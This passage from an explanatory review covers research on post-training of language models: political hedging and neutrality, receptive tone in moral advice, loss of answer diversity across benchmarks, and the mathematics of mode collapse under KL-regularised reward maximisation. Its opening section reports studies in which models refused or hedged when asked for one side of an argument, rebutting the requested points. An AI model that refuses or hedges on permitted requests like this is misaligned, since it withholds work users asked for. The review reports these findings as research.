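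The judge found the models even-handed in 85.5% of pairs. They helped more with the supporting side in 13.4% and with the opposing side in 1.2%. Answers were most uneven on gender, immigration and climate change. The judge also rated hedging from 1 to 5, counting opposing arguments and caveats as well as statements of uncertainty. Answers for the opposing side scored 0.43 points higher on average, and scored higher in every model and every language. The gap ranged from 0.11 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.88 for Cohere's Aya Expanse. Refusals were rare, but the models refused to write the opposing side 2.86 times as often as the supporting side, and most of those refusals came from three models.

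This hedging goes against the user's request, since all of these prompts asked for one side of an argument. Under OpenAI's rules, its models should generally provide that. When the researchers inspected some of the uneven pairs by hand, they found answers that listed the requested arguments and then rebutted each one.

The models generally argued against things less readily than for them, so the gap is not clear evidence of a left-wing bias. The supporting side included positions that are not left-wing, such as "security measures" on crime, "defense operations" on the military and "national identity" on nationalism. Part of the gap could also come from the choice of positions, because some of the opposing ones were strange. Few people oppose "medical services", and a human writer might well add caveats to an article against them.

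The 14.5% of uneven pairs is also uncertain. On a smaller sample, the study's chosen judge found 85.9% of pairs even-handed and a judge from OpenAI found 97.2%. Both judges found the gap in the same direction, so its direction is more certain than the 14.5% figure. The study tested no base models, so it can't show whether post-training caused the gap.

The researchers also asked for neutral passages and measured where each one fell between the same model's arguments for and against. Of the variation in position that they could attribute to language, topic or model, the language of the prompt accounted for 62% and the model for 12%. However, 88% of the total variation was between passages by the same model, in the same language and on the same topic, with differently worded prompts. A survey of views can therefore lean one way or the other depending on how the user words the request.

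### What tuning does to partisan answers

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, tested whether post-training causes this neutral manner by comparing the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 84 unfinished sentences. The base model often completed them in a partisan voice, sometimes left-wing and sometimes right-wing.

| Prompt | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| "Abortion access in America should be" | "a right, not a privilege" | Calls it "a complex and sensitive topic" and lists arguments |
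| "Medicare for All would" | "be a disaster for the American people" | Describes the policy neutrally |
| "Donald Trump's presidency was" | "a disaster for the environment" | Lists key aspects of the presidency |
| "The best way to cook a steak is" | Recommends searing the meat, then finishing it in the oven | Calls it "a matter of personal preference" and lists methods |

Tam included the steak question as a non-political control. The base model recommends a method, while the tuned model surveys several, so the habit of not choosing seems to extend to matters of taste. Tam considers the two answers similar, and both do contain practical cooking advice.

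In earlier work, Tam had used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the tuned model's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. She now scored both models' activity along that direction for each prompt. Tuning had cut the range of scores by more than three quarters, from 1.75 in the base model to 0.40 in the tuned model.

She argues that tuning disconnected the partisan structure from the model's answers without removing it. The best evidence is that the tuned model's activity still distinguishes the parties' tweets very well (an AUROC of 93.5%), and that in her earlier work, artificially strengthening this signal could reverse the stance of its answers.

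A new experiment supports the disconnection but gives less evidence about what remains. Tam added a pattern linked to anti-Biden rhetoric to each model's activity. The base model then called the government's diversity programmes "a joke", while the tuned model described them neutrally. She notes that the partisan score moved by the same amount in both models, but this would happen in any model, because adding a fixed quantity to the activity changes the score by a fixed amount.

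Some of the compression may also have little to do with politics. Tam broke the models' activity into features, recurring patterns that often correspond to a topic or style. Across all the prompts, the tuned model used 244 different features and the base model used 706. The tuned model's activity was more uniform in general, so one would expect its partisan scores to vary less too.

This study does not prove that tuned models hide their opinions. The tuned model may have kept only the ability to recognise partisan views, much as a political scientist can recognise a Republican tweet without being a Republican. The base model wrote as an advocate for both sides, so it had no single opinion for tuning to hide. The study also covers only one model, which Meta tuned with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and rejection sampling (keeping the best of several sampled answers). So this neutral manner can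 arise without reinforcement learning.

Tam's results also help explain why other researchers often find that assistants lean left, and why Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that RLHF strengthened stated opinions. Those tests mostly made the model agree or disagree with a statement. When given an unfinished sentence, the model could survey views instead, and usually did. Tam suggests that the left-wing lean may be an artefact of forcing a choice. That seems too dismissive, because a consistent lean would still matter when a user asks the model to pick the better of two policies.

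### Whether assistants should stay neutral

OpenAI defends neutrality partly as a way to protect people's autonomy. In the Model Spec, it describes forming opinions as a core part of human identity and says that an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* makes the related argument that if the company trained models to decide which instructions to follow based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

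The number of users strengthens this case. A newspaper columnist with strong opinions competes with other columnists, but a popular assistant might give the same opinion to hundreds of millions of people, many of whom don't know it leans one way. The results from *Clash of Languages* also suggest caution. If rewording a prompt can change a model's position, its stated opinion may reflect the wording more than any stable judgement, and users would have little reason to give it weight.

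However, a model can influence people without stating an opinion. Tam points out that an answer about abortion has to start with either rights or risks, and either name specific laws or stay general. These choices can favour one side while the answer still looks neutral. This kind of slant is harder to spot, and so harder to discount, than an openly stated opinion.

Neutrality can also blur the difference between facts and values. A commenter on *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a LessWrong post about the first version of the spec, calls OpenAI's approach well-intentioned but crude. The commenter would prefer a model that reasons well about moral and political questions and separates factual disputes from disputes about values. For example, whether rent control reduces the supply of housing is mostly a factual question, while how much that should count against protecting current tenants is a question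 of values. A model that only reports what supporters and opponents believe leaves the user to work out both, even though it could help a great deal with the factual question.

The case for neutrality is also weaker when users have explained their values. A model asked for the best policy in general may answer based on its own values, but if the user says they care only about cost, it can base its recommendation on that. OpenAI's approved answer about dogs partly does this by suggesting adoption for users who feel inspired to give an animal a home and a breeder for those who need a hypoallergenic dog. This is more useful than a plain survey and doesn't require the model to have an opinion about breeders. The model still has to avoid sycophancy by not accepting users' factual claims just because it accepts their values.

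### Softening a disagreement without dropping it

Some hedging may help people accept disagreement. Psychologists use the term "conversational receptiveness" for language that shows a willingness to engage with an opposing view, even when the speaker disagrees completely. Such language includes hedging claims, acknowledging the other person's perspective, emphasising areas of agreement and phrasing things positively.

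Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) tested this on moral advice in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*. They took posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The replies, some by people and some by language models, all said the poster was in the wrong. AI models rewrote these replies to be more receptive while keeping the verdict, and 200 participants compared the two versions.

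The rewritten human replies scored 1.50 points higher for quality than the originals on a seven-point scale. When asked which version the person would be more likely to listen to, participants favored the rewrites by an average of 1.00 on a scale from -2 to 2. Rewriting improved language models' replies much less, by 0.13 points for quality and 0.24 for listening, probably because those replies were already fairly receptive. Participants who thought the person was in the wrong also preferred the receptive versions, so sympathy for that person doesn't explain the result.

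The experiment changed several features of the replies at once, so it can't show how much the hedges contributed. It also measured what participants expected, not whether anyone who received such a reply changed their mind. The results differ from those of the game with Marvin, where hedges made people look up the answer instead of relying on Marvin's. But a trivia player wants to know whether the answer is right, while someone who has just learned that they treated a friend badly may care more about how the reply is worded.

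Asking for a receptive tone can also change the verdict. Isley and colleagues gave models the same conflict twice, once in the poster's own words and once as a neutral third-person account, and checked which version got the more lenient judgement. A score of 0.5 means hearing the poster's side made no difference overall, and a higher score means the model favoured the poster. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.47 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 0.49. Telling the models to be more receptive raised the scores to 0.56 and 0.54. When the models instead answered first and then rewrote the answer receptively, they scored 0.48 and 0.50, and their replies were still much more receptive than before. At least in this kind of advice, a model can therefore soften its tone without changing its judgement if it makes the judgement first.

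## Do tuned assistants keep giving the same answer?

Researchers test the complaint that tuned assistants repeat themselves by running the same prompt many times and measuring how much the answers differ. They mostly find that tuned models' answers vary less, but the size of the drop depends on what counts as a different answer and whether bad answers are included.

### Measuring how much answers differ

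The simplest measures count the different words and short phrases in a set of answers, so a model that reuses the same phrases scores low. Measures of meaning usually use a separate model to turn each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Answers with similar content get similar lists. The similarity between two answers is close to 1 if they are nearly identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

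Two answers can be similar in wording but not in meaning, or the reverse. "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" share most of their words but express different ideas. "Time is a river" and "The years flow past like a stream" share almost no words but make the same comparison.

A third approach sorts the answers into groups that amount to the same answer, then looks at the size of each group. Simply counting the groups would be misleading, because a model that gives one answer 97% of the time and three others 1% of the time each has four answers but hardly any variety. The effective number of answers takes this into account. It is the exponential of the entropy:

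$$N_{\text{eff}}=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Bigr),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$. If a model gives five answers equally often, the effective number is exactly 5. If it gives them 40, 20, 20, 10 and 10% of the time, the entropy is 1.47 and the effective number is about 4.4. For the model with shares of 97, 1, 1 and 1%, the entropy is 0.17 and the effective number is about 1.2. Someone who ran each prompt ten times would see about 4.1 different answers from the first model, on average, and 1.3 from the second.

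### Repetition within one model

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) ran an early systematic test in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They compared supervised fine-tuning with RLHF in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, using tasks such as summarising Reddit posts. They measured variety by drawing 16 answers to each of 500 inputs and comparing the wording, the meaning and how often the answers contradicted one another. RLHF substantially reduced the variety of answers to the same input. On some measures, even answers to different inputs became more alike, which fits the complaint about a recognisable house style. But the RLHF models handled unfamiliar kinds of input better. The baseline in this comparison had already had supervised fine-tuning, and the Llama model is now old.

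If people name different colours for the word "obligation", each person may be unsure, or each may have a settled association that differs from everyone else's. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) separates these two possibilities using data in which people chose a colour for each of 199 words twice. If one person's two choices are typically 20 units apart on a scale of perceived colour difference, and different people's choices are 40 units apart, the study's score is $(40-20)/\sqrt{2}\approx 14$. Real people scored 15.82, so they have settled differences.

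The researchers used several open 7-billion-parameter models to simulate 150 participants each. They compared the models in pairs, where one had more preference training than the other. Every model scored far below people. Preference training lowered the score by about 0.5 on average, a small drop on this scale, so something else must explain most of the gap. In a second test, about which animals or politicians are most alike, the researchers estimated the chance that a group held more than one concept of a word. For people, the estimate was 43% for animals and 69% for politicians. Preference training lowered the estimate for simulated groups by about 8 percentage points. The Gemma models were a partial exception in both tests. The only true base model gave so many unusable answers that the researchers left it out, so this study also covers only the later part of tuning.

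Murthy and her colleagues tried to make the simulated groups more varied by describing a different person in each prompt. Irrelevant or scrambled text in the same place increased the variety more, so the extra variety was probably noise rather than a closer imitation of how people differ.

### Random numbers, games and poems

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares a true base model, Llama 3.1, with four tuned versions of it, at sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters. One tuned version is Meta's own, and the other three come from Tulu, an open post-training recipe.

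The first task was to pick a random whole number from 0 to 10, and each model answered 1,500 times. The base models' answers were spread fairly evenly, while the tuned models strongly favoured 7. By a standard measure, the tuned models' answers were roughly ten or more times further from an even spread. The base models also picked 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin, so tuning seems to have exaggerated an existing bias.

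When West and Potts asked for ten random numbers in one answer, the 70-billion-parameter Tulu models produced a more even spread than their base model, partly because they avoided repeats. A random list of ten such numbers usually contains about three repeats, and only about one list in 650 contains none. In the tuned models' lists, the most common number of repeats was zero. People also avoid repeats when they try to sound random. The result shows that a tuned model can vary its answers when its earlier ones are in its context.

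The researchers also had the models play two games in which a predictable player loses. The opponent could see the probability the model gave each move and played the best reply to the most likely one. The table shows the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost for the 70-billion-parameter models.

| Player | Rock Paper Scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0.0 | 71.4 |
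| Base model | -15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, SFT only | -21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, with DPO | -34.0 | -30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | -33.6 | -33.6 |
| Meta's tuned version | -50.1 | -38.0 |

The base model was predictable enough to lose at Rock Paper Scissors, but it did better than every tuned version. The tuned models were more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss. The opponent could read the model's probabilities, which no ordinary player can do, but playing against it is a fair way to expose a lack of variety.

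The last task was to write four-line poems on everyday subjects. In four contests, people compared poems by the 70-billion-parameter base model and two of its tuned versions. The base model wrote the winning poem for originality in all four contests, for pleasantness in none, and for preference in only one. Its winning poem about coffee begins "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine", while a tuned model's poem describes a rich aroma filling the air. Across the poems, preference rose with pleasantness (a correlation of 0.34) and was almost unrelated to originality (-0.08).

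Training on ratings like these would push a model towards pleasant poems. But the contests covered only 60 poems, and they measured how unusual each poem seemed, not how much one model's poems differ from each other. A model could score as unusual while writing the same strange poem every time.

### Ten tries at the same prompt

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, tested 20 tuned models on 1,100 prompts that allow many good answers. Most of the prompts came from real conversations with ChatGPT. They ran each prompt ten times on each model and counted an answer as different only if someone who had seen the earlier ones would probably benefit from seeing it too. A story with the same plot and new character names doesn't count. A small model trained on the researchers' own judgements sorted the answers. It agreed with the researchers on 79% of test pairs according to the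 main text and 71% according to the appendix, so small differences between the tested models don't mean much.

The table shows selected results. The usefulness score is out of 10. Repeated answers earn no credit, and later answers count for less because a user may have stopped asking by then.

| Model | Different answers in ten tries | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
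| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Larger models generally repeated themselves more than smaller ones from the same family. The smallest Llama model gave the most varied answers but was less useful than GPT-4o, presumably because many of its answers were poor. A reward model judged the quality of each answer, so the usefulness scores could reflect the biases reward models have, such as favoring vague or confident answers.

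Zhang and colleagues also collected answers from eight of the researchers to 100 of the prompts. When asked for the best car to get in 2023, the eight people named eight different cars, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five answers the paper prints. Overall, the people's answers were more varied than those of the three leading models in this comparison, each run eight times.

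This comparison is a little unfair. Any one of the eight people would probably recommend the same car if asked again, and nobody would call that a fault. A model that always gives its best recommendation is behaving like one person, and whether it should behave like eight depends on what users want. That defence doesn't work for prompts that call for a random answer. When GPT-4o rolled an imaginary 20-sided die, the five rolls in the paper all fell between 13 and 17.

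The models were also able to give the missing answers. When the researchers kept the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one each time, all three models' answers were roughly as varied as the people's. NoveltyBench included no base models, so it shows that finished assistants repeat themselves but not how much of the repetition comes from tuning.

### Likeness between different companies' models

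How often one model repeats itself is separate from how similar different models' answers are. If one company's assistant always recommended a Toyota and another's always recommended a Mazda, each would repeat itself, but a user could get variety by asking both. If both chose at random from the same ten cars, neither would repeat itself much, but asking the second would add little beyond asking the first again.

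In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar answers were within and between models. They ran 100 open-ended prompts from real users 50 times each on more than 70 models and compared the embeddings of the answers. Within a single model, the average similarity of answers to the same prompt was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from different companies in different countries, scored 0.81, and both described a line of iPhone cases with the phrase "sleek, without compromising". The researchers suggest that the models may share training data or have been trained on text written by other models.

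Those similarities are higher than the 0.1 to 0.2 typical of answers to unrelated prompts, partly because answers to one prompt share a topic, length and format even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured how much of the similarity this explains. Using answers shared by Jiang and colleagues, they picked out pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs still had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32% of them scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified the ideas.

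So a similarity of 0.71 between two companies' models may mean little more than that both answered the question. Some of the repetition is still real. In one of the original tests, 61% of pairs of answers from the same model scored above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas.

The original paper's best-known example is the request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues saw two main clusters of answers, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues gave the same request to 15 newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and had an AI model label each comparison. The river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers and the weaver in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. In the 43 original models whose answers they could examine, the river appeared in 90.2% of answers. Schaeffer and colleagues reject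 the description of two clusters, but their count is strong evidence that different companies' models use the same metaphor most often.

In their count, the effective number of metaphors was 6.2 when every metaphor was included, but only 1.9 among answers that committed to one. The difference came from 132 answers, mostly from five of the models, that offered several metaphors to choose from. A user who got one of these answers did see more variety, though the lists themselves may have been much alike.

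Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics the critics tried. On average across all twelve, the most common idea accounted for 39% of answers, and the effective number of ideas was about 3.3. Nobody has collected a matching set of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models. People have long compared time to a river, so they might favour that answer heavily too. The 15 models were all finished assistants, so the results again don't show how much of the similarity comes from tuning and how much from their shared training text.

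### Variety among good answers

A base model's answers may vary partly because many of them are bad. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that only variety among good answers is worth having, and they find that tuning increases this variety.

Researchers gave Llama models and their tuned versions 108 loosely specified programming tasks and asked for 32 programs per task. They counted a program as valid if it ran on every test input without an error, and two programs as the same if they always produced the same output. In an invented example, a base model writes 8 working programs, all different, and a tuned model writes 28, of which 14 are different. Half of the tuned model's working programs are duplicates, but the user still gets 14 different programs instead of 8.

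Preference-tuned models showed this pattern in the real results. They scored higher than base models when both quality and variety counted, but among valid programs they produced more duplicates than models with supervised fine-tuning alone. The higher score needs some caution because the study's main measure counts a working program and a broken one as different. A model's score could therefore rise just because more of its programs work, even if they all do the same thing.

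The researchers also had the models write stories from 100 prompts, and an AI judge scored the stories' quality and similarity. A pair of stories added to the score only if both were good. The table shows the difference between preference-tuned and base models in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean the tuned models were more varied.

| Type of variety | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Taking quality into account | +1.29 | +1.53 |
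| Wording | -0.77 | +1.34 |
| Content, ignoring quality | -2.29 | -4.58 |

The stories became more varied in wording but much more alike in content, with plots that a reader would recognise from one story to the next. A test of wording alone would have missed the loss of variety in content.

The higher score for good stories depends on one AI judge, which may be biased toward the kind of stories tuned models write. Still, the finding is a good reason not to treat every drop in variety as a loss. But it can't explain all the other results. In the random-number test, West and Potts had to discard only a small fraction of any model's answers, and a 3 is as good an answer as a 7. Tuning removed much of the base model's useful variety on prompts like that. For prompts where a base model often fails, such as writing a working program, tuning can give users more usable variety even as it makes the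 good answers more repetitive.

### What recent work by AI models shows

Most of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 models, some of them newer, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, in line with the earlier result, so the problem had not obviously gone away in newer models. But the prompts were different, and the 15 also included older models such as GPT-4o.

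The evidence for the models of late 2026 is less direct. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). None of the six met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts.

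Both habits fit the complaint about narrow answers, but neither measures output diversity. A model that reused a different existing idea in every run would give varied but unoriginal answers. A model that relies on its first attempt doesn't compare alternatives within a run, but that is weak evidence of how much ten separate runs would differ. A shortage of time or poor judgement could also cause a model to rely on its first attempt.

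Narrow output in everyday use doesn't mean that AI models can't produce new ideas. In October 2026, Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*. A model that could only repeat stock answers would not have produced these results.

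But the manuscripts don't measure output diversity either. They answer hundreds of different problems, so they would differ even if the model always gave the same answer to the same prompt. A mathematician also needs only one correct proof of a result, so getting the same one again does little harm. Variety matters more for the roughly 3,600 problems where the model got no result. Ten attempts at a problem would solve it 65% of the time if each had an independent 10% chance of success, but they might do barely better than one attempt if they all followed the same approach.

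## Why does maximising reward favour a single answer?

Suppose a reward model scores one answer at 5.1 and another at 5.0. Few readers would care which they got, but a model trained only to maximise its average score does best by always giving the first, because it loses a tenth of a point whenever it gives the second. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) makes this point about opinions. A model trained this way would express only the majority's view.

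In RLHF, the KL penalty discourages the model from moving far from the original model, and an exact formula gives the mix of answers that best balances the reward against this penalty.

### The mix of answers that scores best

For a given prompt, let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ before reinforcement learning, $\pi(y)$ its probability afterwards and $r(y)$ its reward. Training maximises

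$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\lambda\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence from the starting model. The best possible mix of answers is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the best mix, rearrange the formula to get $r(y)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+\lambda\log Z$ and put that into the objective. The $\pi_0$ terms cancel, which leaves

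$$\lambda\log Z\;-\;\lambda\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}.$$

Training can't change the first term. The sum in the second is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. So the objective is highest when $\pi=\pi^*$. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum.

(Anyone who looks up the papers should check their notation. Most write β for the penalty weight λ, but Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, write β for 1/λ, so a larger β means a weaker penalty in their paper and a stronger one elsewhere.)

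When one compares two answers, $Z$ drops out:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\times e^{(r_A-r_B)/\lambda}.$$

The earlier calculations about sycophancy and hedging used this formula. The difference in reward is in the exponent, so small differences can have very large effects. For example, two answers might be equally likely at first, but one scores 0.5 points higher.

| Penalty weight λ | Share of the better answer | Odds in its favour |
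|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 99.3% | 148 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 99.995% | 22,000 to 1 |

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) say in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that developers often use much smaller weights than these. With a λ of 0.001, which they describe as common, a gap of only 0.1 points makes the better answer about $10^{43}$ times as likely. They conclude that the objective itself often leads to a loss of variety. In those cases, a better algorithm, more computing power or cleaner data wouldn't prevent the loss, because even perfect training would produce a collapsed distribution.

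The influence of λ depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ. But maximising reward still favours a single answer whenever the gaps in reward between good answers are large compared with λ.

The penalty weight, λ, can also determine which answer the model favours. In one simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, a good answer had a reward of 0.75 and a starting probability of about 1.7%, while a better one had a reward of 1.0 and started at about 0.26%. The formula predicts that the two will be equally likely when λ is about 0.13, and that the better answer will be more likely at lower values. In the simulation, the more likely answer did change between λ = 0.15 and λ = 0.10. But with a dozen good answers, usually no single λ would make them all equally likely.

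### From a slight majority to near-unanimity

The same formula shows what happens when raters disagree. If a share $p$ of raters prefers answer A to answer B, a reward model that fits their choices exactly scores A higher by $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If the two answers start out equally likely, the odds of A after ideal training are

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

| Raters who prefer A | Outputs that are A, λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.05 |
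|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 69% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | 99.97% |

If 55% of raters like stories with hopeful endings and 45% like sad ones, a model trained with a λ of 0.05 would write a sad ending about once in 56 stories. Dierking and colleagues warn of the same effect on values, where a slight majority among raters can become a strong preference in the model. A 60% preference for A also produces the same reward score whether everyone finds A a little better or 60% of people love it and 40% can't stand it.

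With a λ of 1, the outputs would match the raters' preferences, but few developers would want that for every prompt. If raters reject a bad answer 95% of the time, a model that started out giving it as often as the good one would still give it in 5% of runs. A smaller λ removes the bad answer, but it also removes the ending a minority of raters prefer. *On the Algorithmic Bias* therefore proposes matching raters' preferences only on prompts where the answer depends on opinion or taste.

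Why can't a developer get rid of the bad answers and keep the variety? *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025), which proves that RLHF and DPO can amplify majority preferences by several orders of magnitude, blames the fact that the KL penalty does two jobs at once. It can be split into two parts:

$$\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}=\underbrace{-\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi_0(y)}_{\text{cross-entropy}}\;-\;\underbrace{\Bigl(-\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi(y)\Bigr)}_{\text{entropy}}.$$

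The cross-entropy part penalises the model for answers that were unlikely under the starting model. The entropy part gives it a bonus for spreading probability over many answers. Since λ multiplies both, a developer who lowers λ to let the model improve on its starting behaviour also reduces the bonus for variety. The proposed fix is to give each part its own weight.

These calculations assume a reward model that matches its raters' preferences exactly. Real reward models have added biases, such as the preference for vague answers, so the view that earns the highest reward isn't always the majority's.

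### Whether the KL penalty keeps every answer possible

One reply is that a KL penalty rules out collapse. The optimum multiplies each starting probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$, which is never zero, so every answer the model could give before training remains possible. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) rely on this kind of protection in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*. They train one model to write plausible but wrong steps in mathematical arguments and another to catch them, and they use a KL penalty and an entropy bonus to stop either from collapsing.

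The reply is correct that the probability is never zero, but a possible answer may still never appear. At odds of 22,000 to 1, someone would have to run the prompt about 15,000 times to have an even chance of seeing the less favoured answer, and at $10^{43}$ to 1, nobody would ever see it.

The KL penalty for collapsing to one answer can be small compared with the gain in reward. If a model starts with two equally likely answers and switches entirely to the better one, the KL divergence is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. At a λ of 0.05, the penalty is 0.035 points. If the better answer scores 0.5 points higher, the switch raises the average reward by 0.25 points, about seven times the penalty. The penalty for settling on one of ten equally likely ideas is also small, at about $2.3\lambda$.

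Settling on one exact wording of a long answer requires a much larger change in the model's output probabilities than settling on one idea, because any particular wording was extremely unlikely to begin with. And if the reward model scores two phrasings of an idea the same, training doesn't favour either one. Ideas are therefore likely to narrow before wording does. This fits the study by Shypula and his colleagues, in which stories became much more alike in content after preference tuning but more varied in wording.

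Developers don't always fix λ in advance. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, in the first paper to apply RLHF to language models, λ was adjusted during training, by up to 2% at a time, to keep the KL divergence near a chosen target. The target limits how far the model moves in total, but not which changes it makes. With a target of 5, a model could still drop nine ideas out of ten, which would account for 2.3 of the 5.

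Another possible protection is to reverse the direction of the KL divergence. The usual penalty averages over the answers the trained model gives. The reversed one averages over the answers the starting model gave, so it charges heavily for dropping any of them, and many researchers expect it to preserve variety. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum is then

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\lambda\,\pi_0(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)},$$

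where $\Lambda$ is a number slightly above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. They argue that this also collapses at common settings. It does so much more gently, however. In the example with a reward gap of 0.5 and a λ of 0.05, the weaker answer keeps almost 5% of the probability, compared with less than 0.005% under the usual penalty. With a λ of 0.001 it keeps 0.1%, so the answer does become rare in the end, but a developer who used a moderate λ would notice the difference.

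### When several answers score the same

Collapse at the optimum depends on differences in reward. If two answers score the same, the exponential terms cancel:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}.$$

In RLVR, every right answer usually earns the same reward. Suppose a model solves a problem by a familiar method 45% of the time, solves it by an unusual method 5% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 50%. With a small λ, the optimum is 90% familiar, 10% unusual and almost no errors. The unusual method is now twice as common, but the familiar one still outnumbers it nine to one, as it would at any value of λ. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that training never favours the rarer of two equally good answers, but the formula shows that training doesn't disfavour the rarer answer either.

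In an experiment with tied answers, researchers asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, for a random whole number that was either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally. They repeated the training with several penalty weights and random starting conditions. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers. In most of those runs it was 1, which had been more likely before training.

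GX-Chen and colleagues present this result as support for their theory, but the optimum doesn't fully explain it. At the optimum, a model that started with more 1s than 2s would have kept the same ratio, and no run would have ended on 2.

In another of their experiments, the collapse was smaller than one might expect. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts with a reward model, which gives different scores to different answers. Ten answers to the same prompt contained an average of 4.01 distinct ideas before training and 3.96 or 3.88 afterwards, depending on the algorithm. Those differences are well within the margin of error. On another measure, the answers became somewhat more alike in meaning, while their wording became more varied.

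Training usually stops before it reaches the optimum, so how much variety a real model loses depends on the path training takes as well as on the formula.

### A feedback loop during training

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look for the cause in how the algorithm maximises expected return, the technical term for average reward. The algorithm samples answers from the model and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. A common answer is sampled more often than an equally good rare one, so it gets more of these boosts and becomes more common still.

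In their simplified model, each possible answer has one adjustable score that sets its probability, and training moves the scores smoothly uphill. If $p_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ and $a_i$ is its reward minus the current average, the lead of answer $i$ over answer $j$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j.$$

Suppose a model gives one right answer 40% of the time, another right answer 30% of the time and wrong answers the rest. Right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average reward is 0.7 and both right answers are 0.3 above it. The first gets a push of $0.4\times0.3=0.12$ and the second only 0.09. If we keep applying the formula, the gap between the right answers widens even though they always earn the same reward. The split is about 71 to 28 by the time errors have fallen to 1%, and 85 to 15 when they have fallen to 0.1%.

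Chance may explain why some runs ended on 2 rather than 1. Training uses only the answers the model happens to give, so a lucky streak of 2s early on could make 2 the more likely answer.

Sinha and colleagues go further and call collapse inevitable under this objective. They also say the leading answer pulls away exponentially, but their formula doesn't support this. For two answers whose rewards differ by $\Delta$, the rate is $2p(1-p)\Delta$, where $p$ is the probability of the better one. This shrinks towards zero as $p$ approaches 1, so the collapse keeps slowing down. If every possible answer earns the same reward, none is above average, and the probabilities change only through random drift.

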